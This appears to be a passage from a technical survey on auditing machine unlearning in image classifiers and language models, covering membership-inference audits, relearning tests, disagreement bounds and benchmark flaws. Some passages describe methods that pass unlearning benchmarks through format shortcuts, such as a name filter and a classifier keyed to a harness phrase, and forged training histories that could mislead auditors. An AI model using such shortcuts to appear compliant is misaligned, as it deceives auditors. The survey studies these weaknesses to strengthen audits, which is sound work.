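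In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) use membership inference to test the whole unlearning procedure. They divide the possible forget data into batches, train on a random half of them together with the retained data, and then unlearn that half. An auditor uses the unlearned model to guess which batches they had trained on. With six batches there are 20 possible choices, so a random guess is completely right 5% of the time. If the procedure satisfied ε = 1 with δ = 0, no auditor could be completely right more than 28% of the time. A reliably higher success rate would disprove the claimed ε.

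On CIFAR-100 with random forget data, the audit's lower bound on ε was 142.5 for a Hessian-based method whose proof assumes a convex loss, although the network's loss wasn't convex. The bound was 79.5 for gradient ascent followed by training on the retained data, and about 0 for a certified method based on clipping and noise. For the certified method, it stayed near 0 even with settings that allowed an ε of 100,000, so a low bound may reflect a weak audit instead of good unlearning.

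Each audit of the uncertified methods took 50 runs of training and unlearning for calibration and ten for evaluation. Someone with only a finished model can't run such an audit. Researchers could audit a forget-only method on public data, but the result would apply to the method on those data, not to any particular downloaded model.

### Recovery after further training

A relearning test trains the unlearned model a little more and measures how much of the forgotten material returns. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, designed a version for image classifiers that needs only the unlearned model and the name of the removed class:

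1. Generate random feature vectors, the kind of input that the network's last layer receives.
2. Run them through the last layer and sort them by predicted class and confidence.
3. Keep the most confident vectors with their predicted labels. Relabel the least confident ones, which lie near the boundaries between classes, as the removed class.
4. Retrain only the last layer on these vectors.

Real images are used only to measure the result, and the forget images can serve this purpose for the removed class. The table gives average test accuracy for a ResNet-18 after removing each CIFAR-10 class in turn.

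| Model | Removed class, before | Removed class, after relearning | Other classes, before | Other classes, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0% | 32.7% | 95.2% | 92.4% |
| Bad Teacher | 1.1% | 96.2% | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| DELETE | 0% | 95.2% | 95.0% | 90.8% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 33.2% | 94.3% | 91.1% |
| Negative Gradient+ | 0.0% | 23.1% | 88.6% | 86.3% |

The retrained model had never seen the removed class, yet it reached 32.7%, because features learned from some classes can also separate others. SCRUB's recovery to 33.2% is therefore not evidence of leftover knowledge. Bad Teacher and DELETE recovered far more than 54.1%, the retrained model's highest score on any CIFAR-10 class. On CIFAR-100, the retrained models averaged 46.7% and reached 80% for one class. Without a retrained model for comparison, a tester would struggle to interpret any but the most extreme scores.

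Failing to recover a class doesn't prove that it was erased. When five CIFAR-100 classes were removed at once, the test recovered nothing from DELETE. With ten removed, DELETE scored 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines recovery with accuracy on the other classes. Dehghani and colleagues consider the version for several classes more fragile because it has to guess which random vectors belong to which removed class.

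An unlearned model can also relearn the forget data too slowly compared with a retrained model. *The Unseen Threat* measures how many passes through the forget data it takes to bring a model's loss on that data to within 5% of the original model's. On CIFAR-10, the retrained model needed 17.3 passes on average. A method that combined gradient ascent on the forget data with gradient descent on the retained data needed only one, which suggests that much of the information remained. SCRUB needed more than 30, so it also differed from retraining.

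In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) distinguish reversible from irreversible forgetting in language models. They applied gradient ascent to Yi-6B, a six-billion-parameter model, and then briefly trained it on the forget text again. The table shows how accurately the model predicted that text.

| Deletion requests | Learning rate | Original | After unlearning | After relearning |
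|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000005 | 78.9% | 60.3% | 76.9% |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 78.9% | 9.1% | 80.0% |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 78.9% | 0.0% | 2.1% |

Forgetting was irreversible only at the higher learning rate, where accuracy on retained text also fell to 0% and recovered only to 1.8%. Gradient ascent had broken the model instead of removing specific information. Membership inference would have been misleading here, because the model's score after relearning was 74.5%, higher than the original model's 70.8%, although it could barely predict any text.

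Some of the recovery may have been new learning, because the relearning data contained the forget text, and Xu and colleagues had no retrained model for comparison. They also report that brief training on unrelated text can restore forgotten behaviour. This is stronger evidence that information survived, since unrelated text doesn't contain the forgotten information.

### Recognizing altered copies

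An unlearned classifier may fail on a forget image but still recognize slightly altered copies of it. *The Unseen Threat* calls this residual knowledge and measures it with the ratio

r = Pr[unlearned model labels x′ correctly] / Pr[retrained model labels x′ correctly]

where x′ is a random small alteration of the forget image. A ratio above 1 means that the unlearned model recognizes altered copies more often than the retrained one. With alterations of size 0.03, which people would hardly notice, over 7% of the CIFAR-10 forget images showed residual knowledge.

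A tester with only the forget data can estimate the ratio's numerator by making 100 noisy copies of a forget image and counting how many the unlearned model classifies correctly. The denominator is the same count for a retrained model, which the tester doesn't have. If the unlearned model gets 60 copies right, the ratio is 2 if a retrained model would get 30 right and 0.75 if it would get 80 right. RURK, the remedy in *The Unseen Threat*, trains the model to misclassify altered copies while preserving accuracy on retained data. This lowers the numerator, but it can also make the model misclassify more of the original forget images than a retrained model would. On CIFAR-10, the RURK model misclassified 14.6% of them, compared with 9.5% for the retrained model.

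The paper also proves that even certified models can disagree with retrained ones on altered inputs. However, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the probability of disagreement that the proof guarantees is at most about 3 in 100,000. The proof also assumes that the two models already disagree on at least half of all possible inputs.

### How often the old and new models disagree

To check whether unlearning changed the model's behavior on the retained data, a tester can run the original and unlearned models on the same inputs and count how often their answers differ. This requires no labels or retrained model, but when the retained data is unavailable, the inputs must come from a proxy sample.

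Let p̂ be the share of n independent proxy inputs on which the models disagree, p_Q the true rate for the proxy's source, and p_R the rate for the source of the retained data. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives with 95% confidence

|p̂ − p_Q| ≤ √(ln(2/0.05)/(2n))

For 1,000 inputs this is 0.043. The true rates for the two sources can differ by at most the total variation distance (TV) between them. Therefore

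p_R ≤ p̂ + 0.043 + TV

If the models disagree on 2% of 1,000 proxy inputs and the total variation distance (TV) between the proxy and retained data is 0.1, they may disagree on as many as 16.3% of inputs like the retained data. If they agree on all 1,000, a more exact calculation reduces the sampling error to 0.003, but the upper bound is still 10.3%. Testing 100,000 proxy inputs would make the sampling error negligible but would not reduce the 0.1 that TV adds to the bound.

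This worst case can happen if, for example, a tenth of the retained texts are in Welsh and the proxy matches the rest but contains no Welsh. The total variation distance between the proxy and the retained data is then 0.1, and unlearning could change every answer to a Welsh prompt without changing the test result on the proxy. Nobody can measure this distance without information about the retained data.

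The bound covers new inputs from the same source as the retained data, but not the retained examples, which the model may have memorized and may handle differently. If inputs rarely repeat, a fresh sample will contain almost none of the retained examples. The total variation distance (TV) between the source and the exact retained set is then close to 1, which makes the bound useless for that set.

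Low disagreement is also no evidence of retrain equivalence, since retraining would change some answers too.

### Benchmarks are proxy samples too

The retain questions in a benchmark are a proxy for everything else people might ask the model. Thaker and colleagues surveyed 72 papers from 2024 on unlearning in language models, and 82% of them tested forgetting and retention with separate sets of questions, even though real prompts often involve both forgotten and retained information.

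They therefore combined TOFU questions in pairs, one about a forgotten author and one about a retained author. A retrained model invented an answer to the first question and answered the second correctly. A model trained to prefer refusals often refused both, even though it had done well on the retained questions alone. ECO, the method that alters suspect prompts, also did much worse on the retained questions when they were paired with forgotten ones. Gradient ascent's scores fell less, but they had started lower.

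Another test replaced one wrong answer in each multiple-choice MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the WMDP forget data. The original model's accuracy generally rose, but after unlearning with RMU, overall accuracy dropped by 28%, to near the level of guessing.

Some methods can also score well by exploiting the format of a benchmark. Thaker and colleagues left the model unchanged and added a filter that refuses whenever a forgotten author's full name appears in the question or answer. The filter correctly classified every retained TOFU question and at least 99.7% of the forget questions. ECO's classifier for WMDP relied on an introductory phrase that the test software added to every question. Without that phrase, it was right only 37% of the time.

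These failures suggest that testers should choose some proxy inputs deliberately, including harmless questions that mention the forgotten subject, because a random sample may contain very few such questions. Testers should report results on the chosen inputs separately, since the sampling bound applies only to inputs drawn at random.

### Checking the procedure

Auditors have to check the procedure and can't rely on the final parameters or a training history, because Thudi and colleagues showed that batches in the history can be swapped for others that produce almost the same training steps. On a small MNIST classifier, a random search was enough to find replacement batches. With 1,000 images per batch, the replacement steps differed from the recorded ones by only about 0.000001. Auditors have to tolerate small differences, because the same calculation can give slightly different results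 on different hardware. Thudi and colleagues acknowledge that stricter checks might still catch their forgeries.

One recommended check is verifiable computation, which proves what data went into a calculation. But a dishonest operator could actually carry out forged steps, so auditors would also need controls on where the data came from.

A forget-only update is easier to verify than retraining because it has few inputs. An auditor with the original model, the forget data and the code can run the update again and compare the result with the released model. For this, an operator could keep:

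- cryptographic fingerprints of the original model, the released model and the forget data
- the code, settings and stopping rule, fixed before the run
- the proxy inputs, how the operator chose them, and the results of every attempted run, including failures

Rerunning the update shows that the operator followed the stated procedure, but whether the procedure achieves retrain equivalence still depends on a proof and its assumptions. If the method adds random noise, the auditor must keep the random seed secret, because anyone who has it can subtract the noise. Someone must also keep the original model and the forget data until the audit ends, which delays the deletion.

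A developer can make later checks much more informative before discarding the training data. The developer could set aside a random sample that the model never trained on, which would make TV zero for new inputs from the same source. The developer could also retrain without a few typical forget sets and publish the resulting deletion floors and relearning scores for later testers to compare with their own.
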